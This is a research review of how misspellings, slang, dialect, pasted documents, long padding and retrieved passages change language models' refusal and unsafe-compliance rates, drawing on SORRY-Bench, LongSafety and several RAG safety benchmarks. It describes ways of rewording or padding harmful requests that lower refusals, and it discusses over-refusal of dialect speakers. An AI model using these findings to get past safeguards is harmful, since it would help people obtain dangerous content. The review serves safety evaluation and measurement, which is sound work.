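If slang changes how often a model refuses, the more likely reason is that the model learned to refuse requests that were worded differently. Word splitting by the tokenizer cannot explain the effect, because "u" for "you" is common online and most slang consists of ordinary words with a different meaning.

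A model first learns language from web text, including many misspelled forum posts, and then learns to refuse mainly from examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. If those examples are all as neatly written as AdvBench, the model may interpret a misspelled request correctly but refuse it less reliably than a neat one. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reviews research consistent with this. One study attributes some safety failures to safety training that does not carry over to new situations, and another found that open models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

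Training can improve a model unevenly across ways of writing, including dialects. Lacalamita describes a study of American, Nigerian and Indian English speakers in which the later stages of training helped most with American English, and the performance gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. The task was predicting what a speaker intended, so the study doesn't show that refusals follow the same pattern.

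Developers could fix part of the problem with little effort by adding misspelled copies of harmful requests to the training data, and some probably have. Misspellings can also make a model safer, because a model that cannot work out what the user wants cannot give useful instructions. We should therefore expect typos to raise unsafe compliance most in a model that understands messy text well but learned to refuse from correctly spelled examples.

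### Misspellings, slang and dialect in SORRY-Bench

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, collected 440 requests that a developer might want a model to refuse, ten in each of 44 categories. They wrote every request as a grammatical command so that they could vary style separately. GPT-4 then rewrote all 440 in several set styles, including misspellings, slang and "uncommon dialects". A small language model they trained on human judgments labelled each response as a refusal or as fulfilment, meaning substantial help with the request.

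The table gives the fulfilment rate on the original requests and the change, in percentage points, after each kind of rewrite.

| Model | Original requests | Misspellings | Slang | Uncommon dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +12 | +14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +1 | +9 | +10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +8 | +5 | +3 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +12 | −4 | −4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −2 | −4 | −1 |
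| Mistral 7B | 67% | +2 | −11 | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +1 | 0 | +12 |

On average, misspellings raised the fulfillment rate by 3.4 percentage points, slang by 1.3 and dialect by 5. With 440 requests and a rate near 30%, two independent runs could differ by about six points by chance. The real margin is probably narrower because both runs contain the same requests, but most of the changes from misspelling are still within it. Gemma 7B is the clearest exception, fulfilling 18% of the original requests and 30% of the misspelled ones.

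SORRY-Bench counts a nonsensical or irrelevant response as a refusal, because it gives the user no help. Mistral 7B, an open model that fulfilled two thirds of the original requests, fulfilled 11 percentage points fewer in slang. It may have refused more often or misunderstood more of them. GPT-4o was among the most capable of the eight models and had the largest increases in fulfillment from slang and dialect. We would expect this if more capable models misunderstand such wording less often, but eight models are too few to confirm it.

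Like Grok-3's rewrites of harmful queries, these may differ from the originals in more than style, because GPT-4 wrote them from examples, following an earlier method for finding prompts that defeat safeguards. The dialect prompts in AIR-BENCH 2024 may have the same problem. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to put requests into dialect, partly to make them more effective against safety-trained models. One result starts "Mate, can ya spell out the steps", which reads more like an imitation of Australian speech than a message from an Australian user.

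### The 2026 audit

The models in that table are now old. In November 2026, for *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues ran all the SORRY-Bench styles on 17 systems: three commercial models, six small open models, and four sizes of the open Qwen3 model, each size with reasoning mode on and off.

Of the 20 styles, slang most increased the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fulfilled unsafe requests, from 17.0% to 26.1%, or from roughly 75 to 115 of 440 requests. Chance would not normally produce a change this large in a single comparison. But this is the largest of 20 results for that model, and the largest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true effect.

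For each model, the audit's tables give one average across six writing styles (misspellings, slang, dialect, questions, technical terms and role-play) and do not list misspellings separately.

| Model | Original requests | Average of the six writing styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% |
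| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0% | 87.7% |

For the three commercial models, the average rate across the six styles is within about two points of the rate on the original requests. Without slang, GPT-5.5's average is about 17.9%, less than a point above its original rate. The small open models' rates changed more, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's nearly doubled. Misspellings could still have had a large effect on one of the commercial models if another style lowered its average.

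Latif and colleagues warn that the rates for the original and rewritten requests may not come from the same generation and judging settings. Settings such as the randomness of a model's answers can affect how often it helps, so some of the nine-point difference for GPT-5.5 could come from the settings and not from slang. The researchers report the figures as measured rates and do not claim to have isolated the effect of style.

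The choice of judge affects the level of these rates even more. On the original requests, SORRY-Bench's own judge found that GPT-5.5 fulfilled 17.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, using a different rubric, labelled 3.4% of GPT-5.5's answers unsafe. This is probably partly because SORRY-Bench includes requests that many people would be happy for a model to answer, such as drafting a lease or suggesting ways to lower high blood pressure. Fulfilling these isn't unsafe. The nine-point rise would not be very worrying if slang mainly made GPT-5.5 more willing to answer requests like these, but the published averages don't show which categories changed.

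GPT-5.5 also returned empty answers to 54 of the 440 original requests, and OpenAI's service blocked another 37 before the model's answer could reach the researchers. A service that blocks fewer slang requests would have a higher fulfilment rate even if the model behaved the same way. The audit therefore measures the product customers use, including any filters around the model.

The weighted sum from earlier gives a rough idea of how much such effects change an overall estimate. If 40% of harmful requests contain errors, the upper limit from ShareGPT, and those errors resemble the SORRY-Bench misspellings, an average increase of 3.4 points would add about 1.4 points to the eight models' average rate of 36%. For Gemma 7B, the same sum adds 4.8 points to a rate of 18%, an increase of more than a quarter. Ignoring typos therefore causes a small error for most of the models in the 2024 table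 and a large one for a few, and a tester cannot know which case applies without running the misspelled prompts. The same sum cannot yet be done for slang, because the error counts do not measure how many harmful requests contain it.

### Changes in both directions

In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open-source models on harmful queries with small changes, including typos and paraphrases that kept the meaning. The changes made responses less stable in both directions, which an average can hide. Some unsafe answers became safe refusals, a shift that a study looking only for new failures would miss.

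*Latent Undertow* (2026) gives figures for typos alone. It mainly studies how typos affect probes, the small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, but it also compares the responses of a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen3 model to clean and misspelled prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 594 pairs of responses, 294 of them to malicious requests, on whether the model had interpreted both prompts as the same request and whether the two responses were the same in substance.

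The decision to refuse or comply changed in 27 of the 294 malicious pairs, or 9.2%. In 15 of these the typo led to compliance, and in 12 to refusal. The changes towards compliance were concentrated in one typo pattern, with rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen3.

With typos, there were three more compliant answers out of 294 on net, or about one percentage point. If typos had no directional effect, 27 changes would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 12 more often than not. The overall failure rate depends only on the net change, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that typos in general make these models less safe. The typo pattern with the 20% rate deserves more attention, although its sample must be smaller.

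A flip rate also needs a baseline, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a request with probability q, two independent attempts will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 5% this is 9.5%, slightly more than the flip rate that *Latent Undertow* reports after adding typos. Real models are more consistent than this calculation assumes, because they nearly always refuse some requests and nearly always answer others. But their answers can still vary with randomness turned off. When Latif and colleagues ran one model twice on SORRY-Bench with that setting in their audit, only 63% of the responses were identical, and the unsafe rate was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other. A typo experiment should therefore compare clean prompts both with misspelled ones and with a second run of the clean prompts.

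Other work suggests that typos and dialect can make models more cautious. In one case study, Lacalamita had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B rate how appropriate it would be to share particular pieces of information in an educational setting. These features shifted the ratings towards more restrictive answers in all three models. In his other case study, on film recommendations, the same changes produced more generic, higher-rated titles. He suggests that models whose developers rewarded standard, assistant-like answers may fall back on such answers when the input is unusual.

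This kind of caution is useful when a request is harmful, but it risks unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. SORRY-Bench cannot detect these because it contains only requests that a developer may want the model to refuse. The risk is plausible, since earlier research reviewed by Lacalamita found that moderation systems flag African American Language as toxic more often than other English. Someone who asks a harmless question in dialect could therefore be refused more often than someone who asks it in standard English, and a test set written only in standard English would miss this. Checking for it would require a test set like XSTest, rewritten in the same styles.

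### Worse advice without a refusal

A typo can also make a model's answer worse without affecting whether it answers. In 2025, MIT researchers tested how the style of patients' messages affects the treatment advice that language models give. According to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*, they made nine kinds of change to more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, including typos, extra white space, informal grammar, dramatic language, and swapped or missing indications of the patient's gender.

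HealthDay's *Typos, Slang Trip Up AI Medical Assessments* (2025) reports that typos, extra spaces and slang made AI models more likely to recommend that patients look after themselves, and that these changes affected advice for women more than advice for men. Self-care advice could do real harm to a patient who needs a doctor. A developer who tracks only unsafe compliance and over-refusal would miss this error, because the question was harmless and the model answered it.

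A patient's writing style might reasonably affect medical advice, since confused spelling can be a symptom and a clinician might react to it too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians and models on the same altered cases, asking whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed further resources. When only the gender or language style differed and the clinical content stayed the same, the models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did. Clinicians can be wrong, but a model that is more sensitive to style than they are is probably reacting to something irrelevant.

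However, *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models handle slang and typos better than earlier language software did, because they learned from their training text how everyday language corresponds to medical terms. It adds that they still need careful prompts and extra medical knowledge to deal with what patients write. The two findings are compatible, because a model can understand nearly every misspelled message and still be slightly more likely to tell its author to stay at home. Even a small increase affects many people if millions ask.

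### Artificial and real errors

Nearly all of these experiments create their errors artificially. In a typical example, *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) used a standard software library to replace letters with neighbouring keys in 10% or 25% of a query's words, leaving a list of common words unchanged. One altered query was "when does the cannes film festival takr place". Wang and colleagues mixed three kinds of error in equal parts: common misspellings from a list of more than 13,000 groups, neighbouring keys, and letters replaced at random.

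People often misspell short common words, but few replace letters at random. Phones correct many slips and sometimes insert a wrong but properly spelled word, which a tokenizer handles without difficulty. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes research on call-centre logs, emails and text messages that found consistent abbreviations and particular users making the same errors repeatedly. If errors are concentrated in some people's messages, a model that handles them badly will fail those people often and everyone else rarely, whereas random typos would spread the failures evenly. According to the survey, researchers disagree about what counts as a natural misspelling. Some include the errors of second-language learners, and others even include scanning errors.

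Two papers imitate real users' errors better. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, generated typos based on each language's keyboard layout and on how people type, and used them to test 18 open models on five tasks. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) simulates different kinds of writers, including second-language learners who make spelling errors and choose odd words, and lazy users who misspell words and write casually. Neither set of errors comes from a safety test, but researchers could apply both methods to harmful requests.

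Artificial typos probably exaggerate the effect of real ones. They often damage rare, meaningful words and leave common ones alone, and experimenters tend to add more of them than people make. Lacalamita found that a model's output changed more when the prompt was altered more heavily, so a single typo probably has less effect than the rewrites in SORRY-Bench. But artificial typos can also understate the problem, because they leave out the abbreviations, dropped words and slang that accompany real typing errors.

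Starting from real messages would avoid most of this. An experimenter could take a logged request with its original errors, have a capable model correct it, and compare the responses to the two versions. Correction seems feasible, since Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT could recover clean instructions from several kinds of damaged text. The open models they tried could not do this reliably. The public logs would supply plenty of misspelled requests for testing over-refusal, but the shortage of real harmful requests limits a test of unsafe compliance.

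## Pasted documents, code and long inputs

A pasted report or a long session with a coding tool can surround a user's request with thousands of words the user didn't write. This text is part of the model's input and can affect whether the model refuses.

### What fills a long request

The most detailed records of long inputs come from coding agents, programs that let a language model read files, run commands and edit code until it has finished a task. At each step, the model reads the session so far and writes either an answer or a command for a tool, whose result it reads at the next step. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged their own work with two such agents, Claude Code and Codex. The logs cover 357,161 steps in 4,265 sessions by 43 developers.

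At the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. New text therefore made up less than 1% of a typical input. The developers typed only a small part of this new text, because an average session had 8.9 steps that began with a user's message and 73.6 that began with a tool's result. The 875 tokens also include some old text, because a server that has discarded part of a session must process that part again and counts it as new.

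These developers were researchers who build AI systems, so they may use agents more heavily than most people. However, *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) reports inputs of a similar size on a company-style deployment of the open model GLM-5.3. Over four days and about 2.2 million requests, the median request had between 50,000 and 100,000 input tokens and between 200 and 500 output tokens. These figures are ranges because the servers recorded only how many requests fell into each size band.

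Much of this text is there before the user types anything. When Gretz and colleagues recorded agents working on standard test tasks, every session began with about 17,000 tokens of tool definitions, which describe the tools the model can use. A system prompt of 26,000 to 27,000 characters, or roughly 6,500 tokens, came next. A 17-token HarmBench request would make up less than 0.1% of such an input.

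Text that a log attributes to the user may come from a program. *RealSWE* (2026) examined 1,533 user messages from coding-agent sessions that developers had agreed to share. An agent had written 542 of them, nearly all plans from Claude Code's planning mode, and another tool had wrapped its own text around 273. Users had written the other 718 (47%) themselves. An analyst who measured the length or spelling of all the messages would mostly be measuring text that software had written or added to.

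Outside coding, the FineServe records show how input length depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 requests into ten task types and found three patterns:

- Programming and commerce requests cluster around a typical length, with a smooth tail of longer ones.
- Law, science, finance, health and social requests have sharp spikes at particular lengths.
- Writing, entertainment and role-play requests spread fairly evenly over a wide range.

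The spikes probably come from programs that reuse the same template, since people typing their own questions would rarely produce so many prompts of the same length. Science, one of the types with spikes, accounts for nearly half of the sample. The task labels are less reliable for long inputs, because the classifier was trained on labels based on at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. It could therefore label a request that opens with a pasted contract as law, whatever the user wanted done with the contract.

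Users also seem to want different things from long inputs than from short ones. In programming, the median reply grows to about 950 tokens for inputs of around 1,100 tokens, then falls to about 520 for the longest inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long inputs more often come with requests to summarise or condense. Writing requests get a median reply of about 155 tokens at almost any input length. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a safety test for long inputs should include many requests to summarise or extract. Most short test prompts ask the model to write something new.

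### Pasted text and code in the chat logs

WildChat's chatbots accepted only text. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that they had no file uploads, so users had to paste in any document they wanted a chatbot to read. But the log does not mark which text users pasted.

Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, searched the opening messages of the extended WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for pasted text accompanied by the user's own request, and found 20,348 likely cases. Two reviewers checked a random 100 and accepted 94 and 93 of them, from which the researchers estimate that at least 16,557 of the likely cases are real. They warn that this does not measure how common pasting is, because they did not count the cases their search missed. The two logs together hold over four million conversations,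 so the result shows only that at least 0.4% of them start this way.

Code is easier to count because chatbots put it in marked blocks, usually with the name of the programming language. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, found such blocks in the model's replies in 587,568 of 3.2 million WildChat conversations, or 18.4%. Because this figure measures code that models wrote, it includes conversations where the user made a one-line request for a script and may miss those where the user pasted a program and asked what it does. A fifth of the blocks were JSON, a data format rather than a programming language.

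Counts that include users' messages don't separate users' code from the model's. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* found 11,429 English conversations in the original WildChat with a labelled Python block from either the user or the model. This count misses code that users pasted without a label, which is probably how most people paste it. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports 22,949 conversations containing Python, about twice as many. None of these studies gives the share of user messages that contain pasted code.

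A model has no record of the paste either. The interface usually sends one block of text, and the model has to work out where the document stops and the user's own words resume. Panthi and colleagues tested this with 300 editing tasks, each made up of an instruction, a passage to edit and then a casual remark from the user, such as "I barely slept last night". If a model put the remark into the edited passage, it had mistaken the user's words for part of the document.

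All 20 models did this sometimes. When the remark was on the next line, the rate was 19% for Claude Opus 4.8, 32% for GPT-5.6-sol and 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it ranged from 8% to 67% across all the models. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the rate. Putting markers around the pasted text reduced the three rates to 2%, 12% and 3%. Claude Code's chat box now marks pastes automatically if they exceed 800 characters or two line breaks, but a third of the 300 test passages would fall below that threshold.

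The remarks were all harmless, so the experiment does not measure refusals, but it suggests how a pasted document could cause a model to refuse or comply wrongly. A model that cannot tell the document from the user's own words might read a threat in a pasted email as the user's and refuse to help the person who received it. It might also treat a user's harmful request as part of the document and carry it out without considering it separately.

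### Safety scores with a document attached

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of short and long inputs. Paid workers found web documents on sensitive subjects and wrote instructions to go with them, each meant to draw an unsafe answer. The test has 1,543 cases with an average of 5,424 words of context. Sixteen models received each instruction alone, placed before the document, and placed after it. A judge built from GPT-4o mini labelled each answer safe or unsafe, with 92% accuracy on a sample of 500.

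All sixteen models scored lower with the document. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a case with a document counted as safe only if the answers for both positions were safe, while the instruction alone needed only one safe answer. If the document had no effect and the two outcomes were independent, the score with a document would be the square of the score without one. The two outcomes are probably related, which would make the scoring rule's effect smaller. The last column of the table gives the square for eight of the models.

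| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Square of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 48.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

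The scoring rule could explain most of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku and all of it for Mixtral, but it cannot explain the fall for Llama 3.1 8B. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below the square, so the document must have had some effect on nearly all of them.

Part of that effect may be that the document made the task possible. One rewriting task, for example, is to exaggerate a patient's symptoms for personal gain. Without the patient's notes, the model has nothing to rewrite, and saying so is a safe answer. The score for the instruction alone therefore includes some cases where the model could not have done harm, so it overstates how often the model would decline.

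The benchmark is more useful for finding out which property of a long input matters than for estimating how often these models fail in ordinary use. The workers wrote three instructions for each document, and the researchers kept the one most likely to cause trouble. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Length, relevance, position and task

Lu and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of relevance by running the instructions from 400 cases in four settings: alone, with random words, with an unrelated document, and with the instruction's own document. The three kinds of added text had the same length. All four models tested, two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3.1, were least safe with the relevant document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. For the Llama models, all three kinds of text gave fairly similar results, which suggests that length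 itself caused much of the drop in safety. Relevance mattered more for the GPT-4o models.

In a separate test on 200 cases, the researchers varied the length by cutting each document into 100-word paragraphs and adding them back from most to least relevant. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew, while the GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. This agrees with the relevance test, because the first 500 words were the most relevant.

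At much greater lengths, irrelevant text can raise or lower refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required simulated tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. Its rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

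A lower refusal rate did not always mean more harm, because a model that can no longer follow its task may neither refuse nor do anything dangerous. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's success on them had fallen from 80% to 40%. The evidence of added risk was clearer for DeepSeek-V3.1. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its refusals fell slightly and its scores on harmful tasks rose, while it could still do harmless ones nearly as well as before.

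There is less evidence on how the position of the instruction affects safety. The main LongSafety score combines the two placements of the instruction, so it does not show which one is riskier. Hadeliya and colleagues tested two models with padding before and after the task, but measured how well the models completed harmful tasks, not how often they refused. Completion fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. People use that order when they paste a document and type a question underneath, so a long document may do less to reduce the model's ability to help them, including with harmful requests. A test of refusals would need to give the same request and document in both orders and report the two refusal rates separately.

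The task performed on the text seems to matter too. Averaged over the sixteen models tested in LongSafety, the safety rate when the prompt included a document was 46.3% for answering questions and below 30% for each of generating text, brainstorming, summarising and rewriting. But each task had different documents and instructions, so some of the gap could come from the subjects that workers chose. LongSafety does not include translation or fixing code. A test that isolates the effect of the task would keep the document and harmful purpose the same and change only the verb, from "summarise" to "translate" or "rewrite".

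It is also less obvious what a model should do with such tasks. If a user pastes a text that contains harmful instructions, a summary tells them little that is new, but a translation could make the text usable to someone who could not read it. A model that never summarized disturbing documents would fail historians, moderators and lawyers.

Safety training on short prompts plausibly explains many of these effects, and training on long ones seems to help. An earlier paper, also called *LongSafety* (2024), fine-tuned open models on long safety examples, and some then matched or beat commercial models. It used multiple-choice questions on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, so it shows that the fine-tuned models recognised the safe answer more often, but not that they would write one. People also design long prompts to defeat refusals, which Lu and colleagues left out of their benchmark.

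### Documents that the system adds

Many products search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model therefore receives a long prompt even when the user types a short question. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) sent 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers.

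For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and eight of the eleven models became much less safe. Harmful paragraphs explain only a little of the increase, since in 94.7% of cases none of the paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers with these harmless sets of paragraphs and with the rest.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
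|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the prompt included harmless paragraphs. Some models repurposed the information. One, given a passage about police using GPS trackers, advised on using GPS to evade pursuit. Others added harmful details from their own training, although the prompt told them to use only the documents. Adding even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and adding more made harmful answers more likely.

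The prompt with documents also had a different instruction: to answer from the material provided. A model that refuses a question on its own may treat it as a reading exercise when it comes with sources and that instruction. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a whole retrieval system and cannot separate the effect of the documents from that of the instruction.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of these causes. They used Claude to write harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and tested five small open models on 346 of them. Each model answered with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents on subjects such as birds and gardens. The table shows how often the models gave the expected harmful answer.

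| Model | No documents | Answer in documents | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure whether the answer was correct, so they don't count harmful answers that differ from the expected one. Majority-vote ratings from three safety classifiers were lower but showed a similar pattern. Documents containing the answer were the most dangerous for every model, and unrelated documents produced the safest behaviour. With documents on the same topic, three models had rates at or below their rates without documents, while Phi-4's rate was slightly higher and Qwen's was clearly higher. In one case Qwen wrote that the documents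 lacked the information, then gave harmful instructions from its own knowledge.

Unrelated documents made these models safer partly because the models declined when the documents did not contain the answer, which has little to do with safety. When Phi-4 was asked about a book's method for causing fatal car accidents and given no documents, it declined because the request was harmful. When it was given documents about gardening, it declined because they did not mention the book. Both answers count as refusals, but the second would presumably disappear if the user found a relevant document. A tester who added random text to harmful questions and saw more refusals could easily conclude that long inputs make a model more careful.

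The two retrieval studies found different effects from harmless but relevant documents, which made Llama 3 8B far less safe in the 2025 experiment but mostly had little effect in the 2026 one. Different models and questions could explain this. An and colleagues took their questions from existing safety tests, which Llama 3 8B almost always refused without documents, so any drop in refusals would be easy to see. The 2026 questions are about facts that appear in an encyclopaedia, and the models already answered up to a quarter of them correctly without help. Each model also answered the 2026 benchmark only once, so small differences could change in a second run.

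*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that safety scores fell when researchers gave models access to search. Scores fell in Gemma models of every size from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

A test without documents could underestimate the rate of unsafe answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of harmful requests reach Llama 3 8B with retrieved paragraphs and the rest arrive alone. The overall rate of unsafe answers would be 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 9.2%, or about 2.1%, which is about seven times the 0.3% that a test of bare questions would give. The true share of requests with retrieved paragraphs depends on the product, and would be 100% in a tool that always searches before answering.

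### Predicting long-prompt scores from short ones

A model that is among the safest on short prompts may not be among the safest with documents. Ranking the sixteen LongSafety models by their safety on bare instructions and again by their safety with documents gives a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The eight commercial models kept nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.9, but among the eight open models it was only 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was the second safest open model on bare instructions and the second least safe with documents. These correlations are rough because each group has only eight models, but the contrast is large.

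The retrieval studies had similar results. In the 2025 study, the rank correlation across the eleven models was about 0.8, and An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Phi-4 was the safest of the five models both without documents and with relevant ones, but Qwen fell from third safest to least safe when given relevant documents.

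The order of models is much easier to predict than their failure rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B all gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions asked without documents. With harmless documents, the rate was 0.7% for Claude and nearly 8% for the other two. A developer therefore cannot tell from a near-perfect score on short prompts whether adding documents will raise the failure rate slightly or sharply. Filters will not necessarily catch the additional unsafe answers, since the guard models in *LongGuard* (2026) detected far less unsafe text at 32,000 tokens than at 250.

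### Harmless documents with alarming words

Long inputs could also cause more refusals of harmless requests, because a longer text has more chances to contain a word that a model associates with harm. If each 100 words of an ordinary document had a 1% chance of containing such a word (an invented rate), a 5,000-word document would have a chance of about 40%. Court judgments, medical records, crime novels and reports on security flaws would have far higher rates.

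Whether models refuse because of such words depends on how well they use the rest of the document. A long report also gives a model more evidence of an innocent purpose than a short XSTest question does. The nearest evidence comes from An and colleagues, who gave the eleven models 445 harmless questions with retrieved paragraphs. Ten models declined fewer than 5% of the questions. Gemma 7B declined 22.2% and answered only 42.5% correctly, apparently because it was poor at extracting answers from documents. Its low rate of unsafe answers in the harmful test was therefore partly a side effect of being unhelpful.

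These were ordinary factual questions, so the results show that documents alone don't make most models refuse. They are weak evidence of how models handle a request to proofread a murder scene. The LongSafety cases don't test this either, because each includes an instruction meant to produce an unsafe answer.

Lu and colleagues found that existing safety classifiers often struggle to use the context. For example, a judge that has not understood a document about cyberattacks may wrongly mark an answer as unsafe when it repeats the attacks to explain how to defend against them. The researchers raised their own judge's accuracy from 89.6% to 92% by adding a summary of the document. A chat model could similarly mistake a user's safe request for an unsafe one and refuse it.

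The increase in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals with random padding is another possible sign. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the increase, and random tokens contain no harmful intent. To test the effect of alarming words directly, researchers could take harmless documents paired with ordinary requests, replace only the alarming words with neutral ones, and compare refusal rates. In a novel or a court judgment, the replacements would have to preserve the meaning.

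### Code requests

Words that may look alarming in prose are routine in code. Programmers "kill" processes, "inject" dependencies and "execute" commands, and none of these is a reason to refuse. A harmful program can also consist entirely of ordinary commands. When someone pastes one and types "fix this", the request gives no clue to the intent, so the model has to work out what the code does. A refusal test made of sentences about hacking would not measure whether the model understands such a program.

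Form is harder to separate from intent when a request depends on the pasted material. A researcher can put a harmful question before or after an essay without changing what it asks, but removing the code from "fix this" also removes whatever made the request harmful. A fair experiment could instead add unrelated files or rename the program's variables, after checking that the program still does the same thing.

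The long-input safety tests mostly leave out code. *RAG-Safety-Bench* includes questions about cyberattacks but excludes requests to generate harmful content. LongSafety's tasks concern prose. In the 2025 retrieval study, software appears mainly in the documents. Few of those documents were harmful, and most of the harmful ones described malware.

The user's words are also easier to confuse with pasted material in code. When Panthi and colleagues replaced the casual remark with one that matched the pasted text, such as a code comment after code, 17 of the 20 models included it in their output significantly more often. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 19% to 56%. The two kinds of remark also differed in meaning, and a programmer might well want a comment kept, so not all of this increase is a mistake. But developers often put instructions in comments, and a model that cannot tell who wrote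 a comment will have trouble deciding whose intent to judge.

A chatbot refuses before any harm is done, but an agent can start work, read files or contact other services before it refuses. Hadeliya and colleagues found a small percentage of such late refusals in their tests. These count as successes in a refusal rate, even if the agent has already carried out part of the harmful task.

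## Lists, punctuation, capitals and spacing

Pasted text keeps layout from its source. A paragraph copied from a PDF often has a line break after every printed line, and an answer copied from another chatbot may keep its markdown, such as asterisks for bold and hash signs for headings.

Typed messages tend to leave out capitals and punctuation. The example prompts that Zhao and colleagues chose from WildChat include "why is it important to preserve africa's national rainforest" and "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Neither has a capital letter or final punctuation. Another, "is lao sao zi a compliment in chinese?", has a question mark but no capitals.

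Researchers have compared these habits between real and simulated users more often than they have counted how common they are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* notes that real users frequently write in all lower case or mixed case. It compares capitals and punctuation using a distance that is zero when simulated and real users have the same mix of patterns. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had nine models write the user's second message in 2,000 English WildChat conversations, then correlated the results with the real messages on 21 features, including capitals and punctuation. Neither measure gives the share of users who skip capitals, which is needed to weight a failure-rate estimate.

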